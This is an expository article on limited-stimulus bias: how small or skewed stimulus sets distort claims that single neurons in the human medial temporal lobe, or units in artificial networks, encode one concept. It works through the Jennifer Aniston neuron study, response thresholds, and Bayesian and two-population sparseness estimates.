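# Limited-stimulus bias in identifying concept-selective units in brains and neural networks

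## What is limited-stimulus bias?

Limited-stimulus bias is the error of judging what a unit encodes from a stimulus set that leaves out other things that activate it. A unit is one neuron in a brain, or one component of an artificial neural network whose activity a researcher measures. A stimulus set is the pictures, words, sounds or texts that the researcher presents to it. The error can arise whenever someone names a unit after a thing it responds to. Neuroscientists speak of face cells, and of concept cells that respond to only one of the people or places tested. Researchers who study artificial networks speak of object detectors. Each name comes from one of the limited number of items in a test.

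Researchers can test a neuron on only a tiny fraction of possible images. In *What do neurons really want?*, a review of how neuroscientists choose their images, Kreiman (2019) notes that a patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, roughly a 1 followed by 3,010 zeros. A typical test session with a human patient covers about a hundred pictures.

### Units and responses

In brain recordings, researchers partly reconstruct each unit from the electrical signal. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe the procedure for epilepsy patients, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start. Wires 0.04 millimetres wide extend from the electrode's tip into the medial temporal lobe (MTL), the region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala. Each wire picks up electrical pulses, or spikes, from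 several neurons at once. Software then sorts the spikes by shape into clusters, and researchers treat a clean cluster as a single neuron. If noise makes the neurons impossible to separate, they call the cluster a multi-unit. Sorting can reveal responses that don't show up in the unsorted total. For example, one wire recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and only after sorting did a response to a picture of the Taj Mahal appear, in a cluster with just 1% of the spikes.

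Neurons also fire when nothing relevant is on the screen, so the experimenter needs a rule for what counts as a response. The rule that Rey and colleagues used has three parts:

- In the window from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the picture appears, the median trial must contain more than one spike, and the count must exceed the average before pictures by more than four standard deviations.
- The unit's average firing rate must stay above a similarly high threshold for at least 100 milliseconds.
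- Spike counts before and after the picture must differ consistently across trials (a paired sign test, P < 0.01).

A strict response threshold is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it also excludes weak, real responses to other pictures, which makes a unit look more selective than it is. When Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) lowered a threshold from five standard deviations to three in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, their average estimate of the share of things that activate a neuron more than doubled.

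An artificial unit is easier to read because it computes a number, its activation, from weighted inputs, and the experimenter can look up that number for any input. The experimenter still has to decide how high the activation must be for the unit to count as selective. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used a strict criterion, under which a unit is selective for a category if its lowest activation for any member is higher than its highest activation for anything else. Comparing average activations is a much laxer test. In a small network that Kreiman trained to sort images into six categories, the unit for biological cells responded most strongly to cells on average, but some pictures of ice activated it more than some pictures of cells did.

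### Selectivity, invariance, precision and recall

A unit is more selective the fewer things in the stimulus set activate it. It is invariant if it responds similarly to very different presentations of the same thing, such as photographs of a person and the person's written name. A unit can have either property without the other. For example, a unit that fires to only one photograph of a man, and not to other photographs of him, is very selective but not invariant.

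Precision and recall measure how well a proposed label fits a unit. Precision is the share of the unit's activations in which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's appearances that activate the unit.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a hypothetical neuron that activates on all pets and nothing else to show why neither precision nor recall is enough alone. The label "animal" has perfect precision, because every activation involves an animal, but poor recall, because most animals are not pets. The label "dog" has perfect recall, because every pet dog activates the neuron, but lower precision, because pet cats activate it too. Only "pet" is perfect on both. (The paper swaps the two names, so its "recall" is precision here.) *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet, an image-recognition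 network, and found that precision gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity.

Precision has a further weakness, which a line of algebra brings out. Let R be recall, F the share of other things that activate the unit, and p the share of all presentations that contain the concept. Then

precision = R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p)).

R and F describe how the unit behaves, while p describes the stimulus set, which the experimenter chose. F also depends on that set, because the "other things" are only those the experimenter included.

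### A unit that fires to one actress

Suppose a unit fires to all 7 photographs of one actress and to none of 80 pictures of other things. These numbers match those for the best-known concept cell, a neuron selective for Jennifer Aniston reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). In this test, the unit has 100% precision because it fired only to pictures of the actress, and 100% recall because it fired to all of them.

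Now suppose that the patient knows 10,000 things and that the unit would also fire to 50 of the others, or 0.5%. This is realistic, since Waydo and colleagues estimate that a neuron fires to 50 to 150 things in a person who recognises 10,000 to 30,000. If the experimenter draws the pictures at random, each has a 99.5% chance of showing none of the 50. The chance that this holds for all 80 pictures is 0.995^80, or about 67%, so the experimenter sees a perfect result about two times in three. Yet if the patient meets all 10,000 things equally often, the actress accounts for 1 in 51 of the unit's activations, which is a precision of about 2%.

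The chance selection of pictures explains only part of the error. Even when exactly one of the 80 other pictures activates the unit, which happens about 27% of the time, seven of the eight pictures that activate it show the actress, so measured precision is still 88%. She appears in 7 of the 87 pictures, or 8% of the set, but makes up only one ten-thousandth of what the patient knows. With R = 100% and F = 0.5%, the same unit has a precision of about 95% when p is 8% and 2% when p is 0.01%.

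Precision depends just as much on how often the patient encounters each thing outside the laboratory. If the patient watches the actress every evening, and encounters her a hundred times as often as any of the other 50 things, precision in daily life rises to 100 in 150, or 67%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the stimuli and their proportions are also given.

### Four faults in a test

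People tend to use the complaint "they didn't show enough pictures" for several different problems. These are worth separating because showing more pictures will solve only one of them.

One form of the bias comes simply from showing too few stimuli, as in the actress example. Time limits how many pictures researchers can show. In the sessions that Rey and colleagues describe, patients see about 100 pictures, six times each for one second, which takes around half an hour. A unit that responds to only one of 100 pictures has responded to 1% of the set, the smallest non-zero share that a set of that size can measure. Rey and colleagues say they cannot rule out responses to other concepts.

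A large stimulus set can also be biased towards the answer the experimenter expects. As Kreiman notes, researchers often start from stimuli that worked in earlier studies, and faces against houses is a popular comparison. He tested a six-category network that had a unit for sports cars, using faces and houses, neither of which was among its training categories. The sports-car unit responded clearly more to faces than to houses. An investigator who saw a neuron respond this way in a test with only faces and houses might well call it a face neuron. The unit's average activation for sports cars was about ten times as high as for faces, but testing ten thousand more faces and houses would not have revealed this and would only have made the wrong answer look more secure.

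The choice of stimuli can also make units look less selective than they are. Researchers working with patients pick pictures of relatives, favourite celebrities and familiar landmarks because MTL neurons respond more often to things that matter to the patient. Waydo and colleagues point out that this inflates the estimated share of things that activate a neuron. The same pictures may still fail to show how a neuron responds to unfamiliar things, so researchers using one set can overestimate how often neurons respond in general and also mislabel a particular neuron.

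A different problem arises when the concept always appears with something else. Gale and colleagues give the example of a network that learns "blue sky implies tanks". If every photograph of a tank has a blue sky and no other photograph does, a unit that responds to blue sky has perfect precision and perfect recall for tanks. Adding photographs of a tank in fog and a blue sky over a beach would distinguish a blue-sky unit from a tank unit. Tests of concept cells have partly addressed this problem. The photographs of a given person varied in background, pose and clothing, and some neurons also fired to the person's written and spoken name, which shares no visual feature with a face. This is good evidence that the neurons weren't responding to an incidental visual feature, but weaker evidence that they weren't responding to an associated idea, because an actress's name also brings to mind her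 series and her colleagues. Rey and colleagues show one unit that fired to Prince William, to Kate Middleton, and to a picture of the two together. If only the picture of the couple had been shown, nobody could have told whether the unit responded to William, Kate or both, and if only William's picture had been shown, the unit would have looked like a William neuron.

The remaining fault occurs after the recording, when researchers report only the units that responded. Suppose every unit in a region responds to a random 50 out of 10,000 things, and researchers show pictures of 100 of those things. About 61% of the units will respond to none of the pictures, 30% to exactly one, and 9% to two or more. If the researchers leave out the units that didn't respond, 77% of the rest will have responded to only one picture. A reader would get the impression that most units in the region are specialized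 for a single celebrity or building, when each unit responds to 50 things and is named after whichever of them happened to be in the set. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the total number of units recorded. Rey and colleagues, for example, report that 45 of the 457 units in their follow-up sessions responded to at least one picture.

### Responding, carrying information, encoding

The statement "the unit responds to the actress" means that the unit's activity passed the threshold when her picture appeared in a test. It is true even if 50 other things would have the same effect.

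A unit carries information about the actress if an observer who knows its activity can better guess whether she is present. When the hypothetical unit fires, the probability that the patient is looking at the actress rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 51, a nearly two-hundredfold increase, and when it stays silent, she is absent. A unit can therefore be highly informative about a concept even if its precision is only 2%.

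This kind of information is also easy to find. A simple classifier could tell faces from houses 86% of the time using the six units of Kreiman's network, which had never learned either category. In the conference abstract *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) report units that respond selectively to faces in a version of AlexNet whose weights were randomly shuffled, so the network had not learned what a face is.

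"Encodes" is a stronger claim. It means that the activity stands for the concept within the system and that other parts of the system use it that way. Kreiman argues that a selective response does not establish this. As evidence of abstract meaning, he would want a neuron that responds similarly to a tennis ball and a tennis racket, which look different but are related, and differently to a tennis ball and a lemon, which look similar but are unrelated. He also proposes that researchers treat ordinary vision networks as the null hypothesis and claim abstract meaning only when such a network cannot account for the result. He adds that failing to show meaning does not show its absence. Even a neuron that passed his test might play no part in recognising anything, and researchers would have to remove or alter it and see what changes to find out.

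The most extreme claim of this sort is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the idea to two sources. In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units", single neurons at a late stage of visual processing that represent faces, hands, places and the like. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin, who did not know of Konorski's proposal, told his MIT students a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. The surgeon removes them all from Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, who can still conceive of mothers in general afterwards, but not of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, warns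 against treating the two ideas as one and notes that later authors often left unclear whether such a cell was for *my* grandmother or for *a* grandmother.

Lettvin's surgeon recorded the cells' responses and then removed the cells. Recordings from patients show which cells respond, but not what happens when those cells are lost. *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing* (2016) looks for that evidence in clinical history. It reports no known case of a person losing recognition of a single, highly familiar object, and counts this against any causal role for such cells. The argument has some force, but less than it seems. As Gross notes, many cells might represent the same grandmother, so losing one or two need not matter. To erase recognition of her alone, an injury would have to destroy all of those cells and spare their neighbours, which a stroke is unlikely to do.

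Limited-stimulus bias most directly threatens the "nothing else" part of the definition, because no finite list of failures to respond can prove it for a human brain. Gale and colleagues avoided this problem by using a task small enough to check every unit against every pattern. They trained networks on patterns of 500 binary digits, with 500 patterns in their standard set. Usually between 0 and 10% of the units in the middle layer passed their strict test. These results still apply only to the patterns in the task, out of the 2^500 possible patterns of that length. Gale and colleagues accept this limit and leave it to experimenters and reviewers to decide what counts as a reasonable set.

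## How were concept cells found?

Researchers recording from epilepsy patients in Los Angeles first found concept cells by accident. One unit responded to three different images of Bill Clinton and to nothing else they showed. Units in other recordings responded only to the Beatles, to cartoons from *The Simpsons* or to Michael Jordan. Three members of the group had already found units that responded to whole categories, such as a neuron that fired to every animal picture and to none of seven other kinds. The Clinton unit raised the narrower question of whether a neuron that responds to a particular individual, such as one's own dog, also responds to several different views of that individual and to its name. Reddy gives the dog example in *Visual Representations in the Human MTL*, a thesis chapter on the experiment that followed.

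Researchers cannot tell from one photograph per person whether a unit responds to the person or only to that photograph. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore designed their 2005 experiment to first find what activated a unit, then test the unit with many versions of that person or object.

### Screening, then testing

Eight patients took part in a total of 21 testing sessions. Their doctors chose where to place the electrodes, so the experimenters could not choose which neurons to record.

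In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some the team chose after interviewing the patient. The team quickly analysed the recordings and picked out every picture that had produced a response in at least one unit. If there weren't enough of these, they added the remaining pictures with the strongest responses. In a testing session, they then showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing they had picked, mixed with single pictures of unrelated faces, houses and animals. An average testing session had 89 pictures and included multiple views of 14 individuals or objects.

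Repeating the measurement is a strength of this design. A session with 47 units and 94 pictures gives over 4,400 unit-picture pairs, and by chance some will look like responses. A chance result in the morning is unlikely to recur in the testing session, and almost all the published results come from testing sessions.

Because sessions were short, every extra view of one actress took the place of a picture of something else. Fourteen things with at least three views each fill at least 42 of the 89 places. A testing session therefore tests well whether a unit responds to varied pictures of the actress, but it is a weaker test of whether the unit responds to anything else. The screening session covered more things, but its results apply to the same unit only if the wire was still picking up the same neuron. Recording conditions can change within hours, so the team ran the two sessions close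 together.

### What counted as a response

For each picture, the team counted a unit's spikes from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, then took the median across the six presentations. They treated this as a response if the median was at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the unit's average count before pictures appeared. Because the rule uses the median, a burst of spikes on only one or two presentations doesn't qualify as a response.

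The rule needs both conditions because units differ widely in how often they fire. The Jennifer Aniston unit was almost silent between pictures, averaging 0.02 spikes, so five standard deviations above its average was only 0.82 spikes. Without the second condition, a single spike would have been enough. Another unit averaged 2.64 spikes with nothing relevant on the screen. Two spikes would have been below its average, so only the first condition mattered.

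Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, about half of them single neurons and the rest multi-units. On average, a responsive unit responded to 2.8% of the pictures in its session, or two or three pictures out of 89. A few units responded to far more, up to 22.8%, so many of the others must have responded to only one or two pictures. The patients saw at least three views of each person the team had picked, so a typical responsive unit did not respond to every view of a person.

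The number of units depends partly on judgement. Reddy reports that the researchers adjusted the output of the spike-sorting software about 20% of the time and decided by eye whether a cluster was one neuron or several. Her chapter gives 998 units for the eight patients and the published paper gives 993, a difference too small to matter here.

### Comparing a person with 99 random groups

The team then used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard method from signal detection, to distinguish units that responded to a person from units that responded to a particular photograph.

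The curve for the Aniston unit comes from lowering a threshold step by step, starting above the unit's strongest response to any of the 87 pictures. At each step, the share of Aniston pictures with responses above the threshold is plotted against the share of other pictures with responses above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen Aniston picture produced a stronger response than a randomly chosen picture from the rest, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means that every Aniston picture produced a stronger response than any of the rest, and 0.5 means that an Aniston picture was as likely to produce the weaker response as the stronger one.

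The team then calculated the same area for 99 groups of seven pictures drawn at random from the session. They called a unit invariant only if the area for the real person was larger than all 99. A grouping unrelated to the unit's responses would pass this test about once in 100 attempts, so one or two of the 132 units should pass by chance, but 51 did. Two other versions of the analysis gave 49 and 55, so the result hardly depends on the choice of statistic.

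This procedure does rule out units that respond to a single photograph. Suppose a unit fired to one of the seven Aniston pictures and nothing else. About eight of the 99 random groups would include that picture and score as high as the Aniston group, so the unit would fail.

Units could still pass without responding to every view. The median area among the 51 was 0.94, and the lowest was 0.76. A unit would score 0.76 if it responded to about half of a person's pictures and to no others.

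The random groups are much less useful for choosing between two plausible labels. Seven pictures drawn at random might include a spider, a tower, a stranger and a horse. If Aniston were the only blonde woman in the set, a unit that responded to all blonde women would pass the comparison with such mixtures as easily as a unit that responded only to her. Researchers would need pictures of other blonde women to distinguish the two, whatever statistical test they used.

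Of the 51 invariant units, 38 responded to particular people, six to buildings, five to animals and two to food. Eight of the 51, or roughly one in six, were found to respond to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object, even though the test covered only about 14 things in depth.

### Aniston, Berry and the Sydney Opera House

The Aniston unit was in the left hippocampus. It fired about five spikes to each picture of her alone, mostly between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and it fired very weakly or not at all to the other pictures. The area under its ROC curve was 1.00, the maximum.

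Yet the unit did not respond to pictures of Aniston together with Brad Pitt. The analysis counted these as "other" pictures, so the lack of response improved the unit's score. But they do show Aniston, so the unit's recall for pictures of her is below 100%. The name "Jennifer Aniston neuron" may therefore be too broad, because it covers pictures that didn't activate the unit. It may also be too narrow, because it may leave out things that would have activated the unit but weren't shown.

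A unit in another patient's right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It also responded to pictures of Berry dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to pictures of Catwoman without Berry. This is probably the paper's most informative comparison, because if the unit had been responding to the costume or the character, the other Catwoman pictures should have activated it too.

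The third example responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House and of the Baha'i Temple, and to the words "Sydney Opera" but not "Eiffel Tower". The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house. The response seems to have followed what the patient thought the building was, which is good evidence that the unit reflected recognition and not just shape. But if the researchers hadn't asked the patient, the same recording would have looked like a unit that responds to two landmarks. This was also a multi-unit, so perhaps no single neuron responded to all of these stimuli.

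Quian Quiroga and colleagues defined invariance as responding "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" to pictures of one individual or thing, and they gave three reasons for not claiming that any neuron codes for only one. First, some units responded to more than one individual. Second, the short sessions let them explore only "a tiny portion of stimulus space". Third, if each neuron responded to just one of the thousands of things a patient knows, a hundred pictures would almost never include one that it responded to. They found such pictures quite often, which suggests that each neuron responds to several things, in line with Waydo and colleagues' later estimate of 50 to 150.

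### Names, voices and smells

In 18 of the 21 testing sessions, patients also saw written names. Eight units responded to an individual and to that individual's name, but to no other name. Such units, like the Halle Berry unit, were rare, making up 6% of the 132 responsive units and less than 1% of all the units recorded.

Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), added names spoken by a computer voice. For each person who had activated a unit, the patient saw three different pictures and both read and heard the person's name. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a paper arguing that grandmother cells are common, quotes two results. A unit in one patient's hippocampus responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly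 to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A unit in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to both forms of his name, but to none of the other pictures, texts or sounds.

The 2009 experiment also showed that responses became more consistent across pictures, text and sound along the chain of areas that make up the MTL. According to National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues*, some neurons responded to the scientists running the experiment, whom the patients had met only a day or two before. If a unit can start responding to a new person that quickly, even a complete list of what activates it could soon be out of date.

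More recent work has extended this to smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word. Another neuron, in a region that processes smells, responded to liquorice in all three forms and to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets. A test with only pictures and words could have missed the response to anise.

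### Which units count as concept cells?

The 2005 paper does not use the term "concept cell", which became common later. Research groups now apply it to units that have passed quite different tests.

The loosest definition requires only that a unit prefer one picture. Kyzar, Kamiński and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task*, released recordings from patients who viewed 54 to 64 pictures, six times each. They first tested whether a unit's firing differed between pictures (P < 0.05), and then whether its response to the preferred picture was significantly larger than its responses to the others. In the MTL, 138 units qualified, which they report as 33%. That percentage implies 421 MTL units, although the paper elsewhere gives 449. They say that they mean visually selective cells and did not require a response to text or sound.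 They also did not require a response to several views of the same thing, so a unit that responds to one particular photograph could qualify.

These units are unlikely to be mostly noise. In the medial frontal cortex, only 5% of units passed, about the rate expected by chance from a test at P < 0.05. The rate in the MTL was six times as high. But showing that a unit responds to a particular person takes much more evidence than showing that it distinguishes between pictures.

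The number of units that count as concept neurons depends on the statistical threshold as much as on the definition. In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) recorded 216 hippocampal units in patients who saw an average of 109 pictures, six times each. At the usual threshold of P < 0.0005, 58 units counted as concept neurons. At P < 0.05, 155 did, or 72% of the units.

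Many of the extra 97 units in the larger count are probably false alarms. Each unit could pass on any of about 109 pictures, and the threshold was not corrected for that number. If the tests were independent and exactly as strict as their nominal level, a unit that responded to nothing would have a 5% chance of passing at the strict threshold and a more than 99% chance at the loose one. The actual test must be more conservative than this, since 61 units failed even the loose version.

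Kolibius and colleagues had a good reason to loosen the threshold, because they were looking for neurons that respond to a whole remembered episode and wanted to exclude any that might only be responding to a picture in it. Wrongly calling a unit a concept neuron does little harm for that purpose. The number of episode neurons fell only from 38 to 36. They also note that the proportion of units classed as concept neurons depends on how much the patients are shown, so it isn't a fixed property of the hippocampus.

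Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, used a stricter definition. Their 17 patients saw 100 to 150 pictures in the morning, and the researchers picked up to 12 that seemed to produce selective responses. In the evening, they showed these pictures and their written names 20 times each. Of 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers excluded 25 that responded to more than one and called the remaining 314 "selective neurons". They used the term "concept cell" only for the 86 of these that also responded to the written name.

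| Study | Units recorded | What a unit had to do | Units that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | 993 | Respond to at least one picture | 132 (13%) |
| | | Respond consistently to different views of one thing | 51 (5%) |
| | | Respond to an individual and the written name | 8 (0.8%) |
| Kolibius and colleagues | 216 | Respond to at least one picture, P < 0.0005 | 58 (27%) |
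| | | The same, P < 0.05 | 155 (72%) |
| Kyzar and colleagues | 421 | Prefer one picture | 138 (33%) |
| Niediek and colleagues | 1,415 | Respond to exactly one of up to 12 pictures | 314 (22%) |
| | | Also respond to the written name | 86 (6%) |

The share of units that responded to both a picture and a name was about 0.8% in the 2005 study and 6% in the sleep study. The sleep study showed each item 20 times instead of six and used different response criteria, so its higher share does not show that the brain regions or patients differed. The 6% may be too low, because patients in the first four sessions did not see written names, so no unit recorded in those sessions could be counted.

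Requiring a response to the name seems to pick out a distinctive group, at least in the hippocampus. After the evening test, the patients learned a story that linked the pictures, then recalled its contents in order. In the five seconds before each picture appeared as feedback, hippocampal units that preferred that picture fired more than usual, and the increase was significantly larger in concept cells than in selective neurons as a whole. This firing is better evidence of a link to meaning than a response to a picture, because the picture wasn't yet on the screen. There was no such difference between the two groups in the amygdala. In the parahippocampal cortex, only 15 of 123 selective neurons responded to the name, and neither group fired significantly more during recall.

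The researchers kept recording overnight. During deep sleep, pairs of hippocampal concept cells whose concepts had appeared in the story tended to fire together more than pairs of unresponsive units with similar firing rates. The difference was largest during ripples, brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus, when the average correlation was 0.18 for the concept cell pairs and 0.04 for the unresponsive pairs. The concept cell average came from only 13 pairs. The order in which selective neurons fired did not match the order of the story.

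The "unresponsive" units in that comparison did not respond to the pictures chosen for the patient, but Niediek and colleagues say that any of them might have proved to be a selective neuron or a concept cell if the researchers had shown its preferred concept. That could apply to more than 1,000 of the 1,415 units.

The same reasoning applies to the 314 units that did respond. They count as selective because they responded to one picture out of at most 12, but a unit with many other preferred concepts could easily do the same. If a set of 12 included one of the 50 things that activate the hypothetical unit described earlier, and the other 11 pictures were chosen at random, the unit would look selective about 95% of the time. The researchers did not choose their pictures at random, so this figure doesn't apply exactly to their study. Still, a larger set could reveal concept cells among the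 unresponsive units and show that some of the 86 concept cells respond to more than one concept.

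## How much can a hundred pictures tell us about one neuron?

A neuron that responds to one picture out of 100 could respond to many more or far fewer than 1% of the things the patient knows. If the patient knows 10,000 things, the obvious estimate is that the neuron responds to 100 of them. We can calculate how likely neurons that respond to more or fewer things are to produce the same result by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability that something happens a given number of times in a series of independent trials.

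Let a be the neuron's sparseness, the fraction of all relevant things that activate it. A smaller number means a sparser response. If researchers choose S things at random and show a picture of each, the probability that the neuron responds to exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(S, k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(S − k)

where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of S. For one response to 100 pictures, this becomes 100 · a · (1 − a)^99. The probability is 30% for a neuron that responds to 50 things out of 10,000, 37% for one that responds to 100, and 27% for one that responds to 200, so the result barely helps to distinguish between them. A grandmother cell would produce it only 1% of the time, because the one thing it responds to would have to be among the 100 shown.

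### One response, or none

Estimating a from the result also requires a prior, which is a judgement made before the test about how likely each value of a is. The simplest prior is flat and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives an average estimate of (k + 1)/(S + 2).

If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, the average estimate of the share of things it responds to is 2/102, or about 2%, twice the observed 1%. There is a 95% probability that the true share lies between 0.24% and 5.4%. For a patient who knows 10,000 things, that range is 24 to 540 things.

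If the neuron responds to none of the 100 pictures, the average estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. The 95% upper limit is 2.9%, found by solving (1 − a)^101 = 0.05. A neuron that stayed silent throughout the test could still respond to 290 things out of 10,000.

These figures depend heavily on the flat prior. Before the test, the prior gives a 99% probability that the neuron responds to more than 1% of everything, and a hundred pictures are too few to correct that assumption if it is wrong.

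Showing more pictures would help, but it quickly becomes impractical for very selective neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to an actress and to 49 other things out of 10,000. Researchers would need to show pictures of about 600 things to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 49. They would need about 2,800 if only nine other things activate the neuron, and 9,500 if only one does. At the pace Rey and colleagues describe, about half an hour per hundred pictures, these tests would take 3, 14 and almost 48 hours.

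Researchers can learn more from the same sessions by combining the results of many neurons. If they test 1,000 similar neurons with 100 pictures each, they have 100,000 chances to observe a response, enough to measure even a very small average sparseness. But it is hard to know whether the neurons are similar.

### Waydo and colleagues' estimate

Waydo and colleagues combined 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. For each session, they started from a flat prior and calculated how probable each value of a was, given how many units had responded and how many pictures had activated at least one unit. They then averaged the 34 resulting curves.

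The averaged curve peaks at a sparseness of 0.23%, but a long tail towards higher values raises its mean to 0.54%. Their estimate of 50 to 150 things per neuron uses the mean; the peak would have given about 20 to 70. With roughly a billion neurons in the MTL, they calculate that a typical picture activates about 5 million of them at a sparseness of 0.54%, and more than 2 million at 0.23%.

The calculation assumes that each neuron either responds or does not. It also treats the pictures as independent of one another, and the neurons too, apart from their responses to the same pictures. It assumes that all the recorded neurons have the same sparseness. Waydo and colleagues suggest that the width of the averaged curve can show the range of sparseness in the MTL, but the calculation for each session still assigns the same sparseness to every unit in that session.

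The researchers acknowledge biases in both directions. Their estimate may be too high because the patients knew the people and places in the pictures well, and because many neurons near the wires never fire during a session. As many as 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of a tetrode (a bundle of four wires) in one part of the hippocampus, yet recordings typically yield only one to five identified units per electrode. The researchers therefore call their result an upper bound.

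The estimate may also be too low, because some of the unresponsive units may not be involved in recognising objects. Waydo and colleagues tested this by leaving out half of the unresponsive units, which raised the mean from 0.54% to 0.9%. They consider this bias small, but it would raise the estimate to between 90 and 270 things per neuron, so the term "upper bound" seems too strong.

They also raise the possibility that the neurons signal that something is familiar or recent. Each might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking, which would change what the number means.

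### Too few units, about the right number of pictures

We can use the same data to check the assumption that all units share a single sparseness. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. At a sparseness of 0.54%, about 15.9 units should respond to at least one picture, and about 17.9 pictures should activate at least one unit. On average, Waydo and colleagues found 16.4 such pictures, close to the expected number, but only 7.9 responsive units, about half as many as expected. They concluded that the model agreed very well with the data, but this is hard to accept for the number of responsive units.

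Lowering the sparseness doesn't solve the problem. Collins and Jin calculate in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that a value of 0.23% gives the right number of responsive units, 7.7, but predicts that only 8.1 pictures would activate any unit. No single value gives both numbers, because the real responses were concentrated in fewer units than the model predicts. One would expect this if a few neurons respond to many things and most respond to very few.

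The independence assumption may also be wrong. On average, 4.1% of the pictures activated two or more units at once, compared with 2.2% expected at a sparseness of 0.54%. Collins and Jin's own model, which has two kinds of neuron, does not fit this result any better. They suggest that some nearby neurons may fire together, or that the mismatch may come from averaging over sessions with very different numbers of units, from 18 to 74.

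### Two groups of neurons

A stronger test needs counts of the units that responded to no pictures, one, two, and so on. *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing* (Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues, 2008) includes graphs of these counts for four regions of the MTL. The team recorded 3,278 units in 96 sessions with 35 patients and reported that 398 units (12%) responded to at least one picture.

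Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, read the counts off the graphs and fitted three models to them. They borrowed their method from particle physics, where researchers also study rare events in a very large number of trials. Their counts add up to 412 responsive units instead of 398, a small discrepancy that may come from reading the graphs.

Their first model gives every unit the same sparseness. The second has a responsive group and a group that never responds. The third also has two groups, but both can respond, at different rates. If a share f of the units has sparseness a₁ and the rest have sparseness a₂, the probability of k responses is

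P(k) = C(S, k) · [f · a₁^k · (1 − a₁)^(S − k) + (1 − f) · a₂^k · (1 − a₂)^(S − k)]

The table shows the counts for the 1,194 units in the hippocampus. Patients saw an average of 97 pictures per session. The expected numbers are calculated from Magyar and Collins's rounded estimates.

| Pictures a unit responded to | Units observed | All units at 0.26% | 21% at 1.3%, the rest silent | 6% at 2.6%, 94% at 0.1% |
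|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 90 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 57 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | Less than 1 | 10 | 18 |

If all the units shared a single sparseness, about 235 of them should have responded to exactly one picture, twice as many as were observed, and almost none should have responded to four or more. Magyar and Collins measured the mismatch with a chi-square statistic, which divides each squared difference between observed and expected counts by the expected count, then adds up the results. A good fit would give about 4 for this model, but they got about 510.

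Adding a silent group reduces the statistic to 20, but a good fit would give about 3. This model still produces too few units with one response and too many with two. When Magyar and Collins allow the second group to respond occasionally, the statistic falls to 2.3, close to the 2 expected for a good fit. In their table, 6% of the units are in the more responsive group and 94% are in the ultra-sparse group. Their abstract gives 7% and 93%, but the difference is within the margin of error of one percentage point.

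The model's exact match to the count of 113 units with one response is weaker evidence than it looks, because Magyar and Collins chose its three parameters to fit these counts. The model's fit to the whole pattern is stronger evidence, because the simpler models don't fit it.

They also regard the result as confirming a prediction that Collins and Jin made from the 2005 Jennifer Aniston data. That prediction has a weaker basis. Collins and Jin assumed that 51 of the 132 responsive units had responded to a single picture and the other 81 to several, but they appear to have mistaken the number of units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues classed as invariant, which was 51, for the number that responded to a single picture. Mormann and colleagues' counts avoid this problem because they record how many pictures each unit responded to.

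### What one response means now

Replacing the flat prior with Magyar and Collins's estimates gives a much more useful answer about a particular hippocampal neuron. Of the 113 units expected to respond to exactly one picture, about 99 (87%) come from the ultra-sparse group, and each of these would respond to about 10 things out of 10,000. The other 13% come from the more responsive group, and each would respond to about 260.

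On average, a neuron that responded to one of 97 pictures would respond to about 42 things out of 10,000. That is far below the 200 or so from the flat prior, but the average describes neither group well. A researcher who assumes that such a neuron responds to about 10 things will usually be roughly right, but will be wrong by a factor of 26 about one time in eight.

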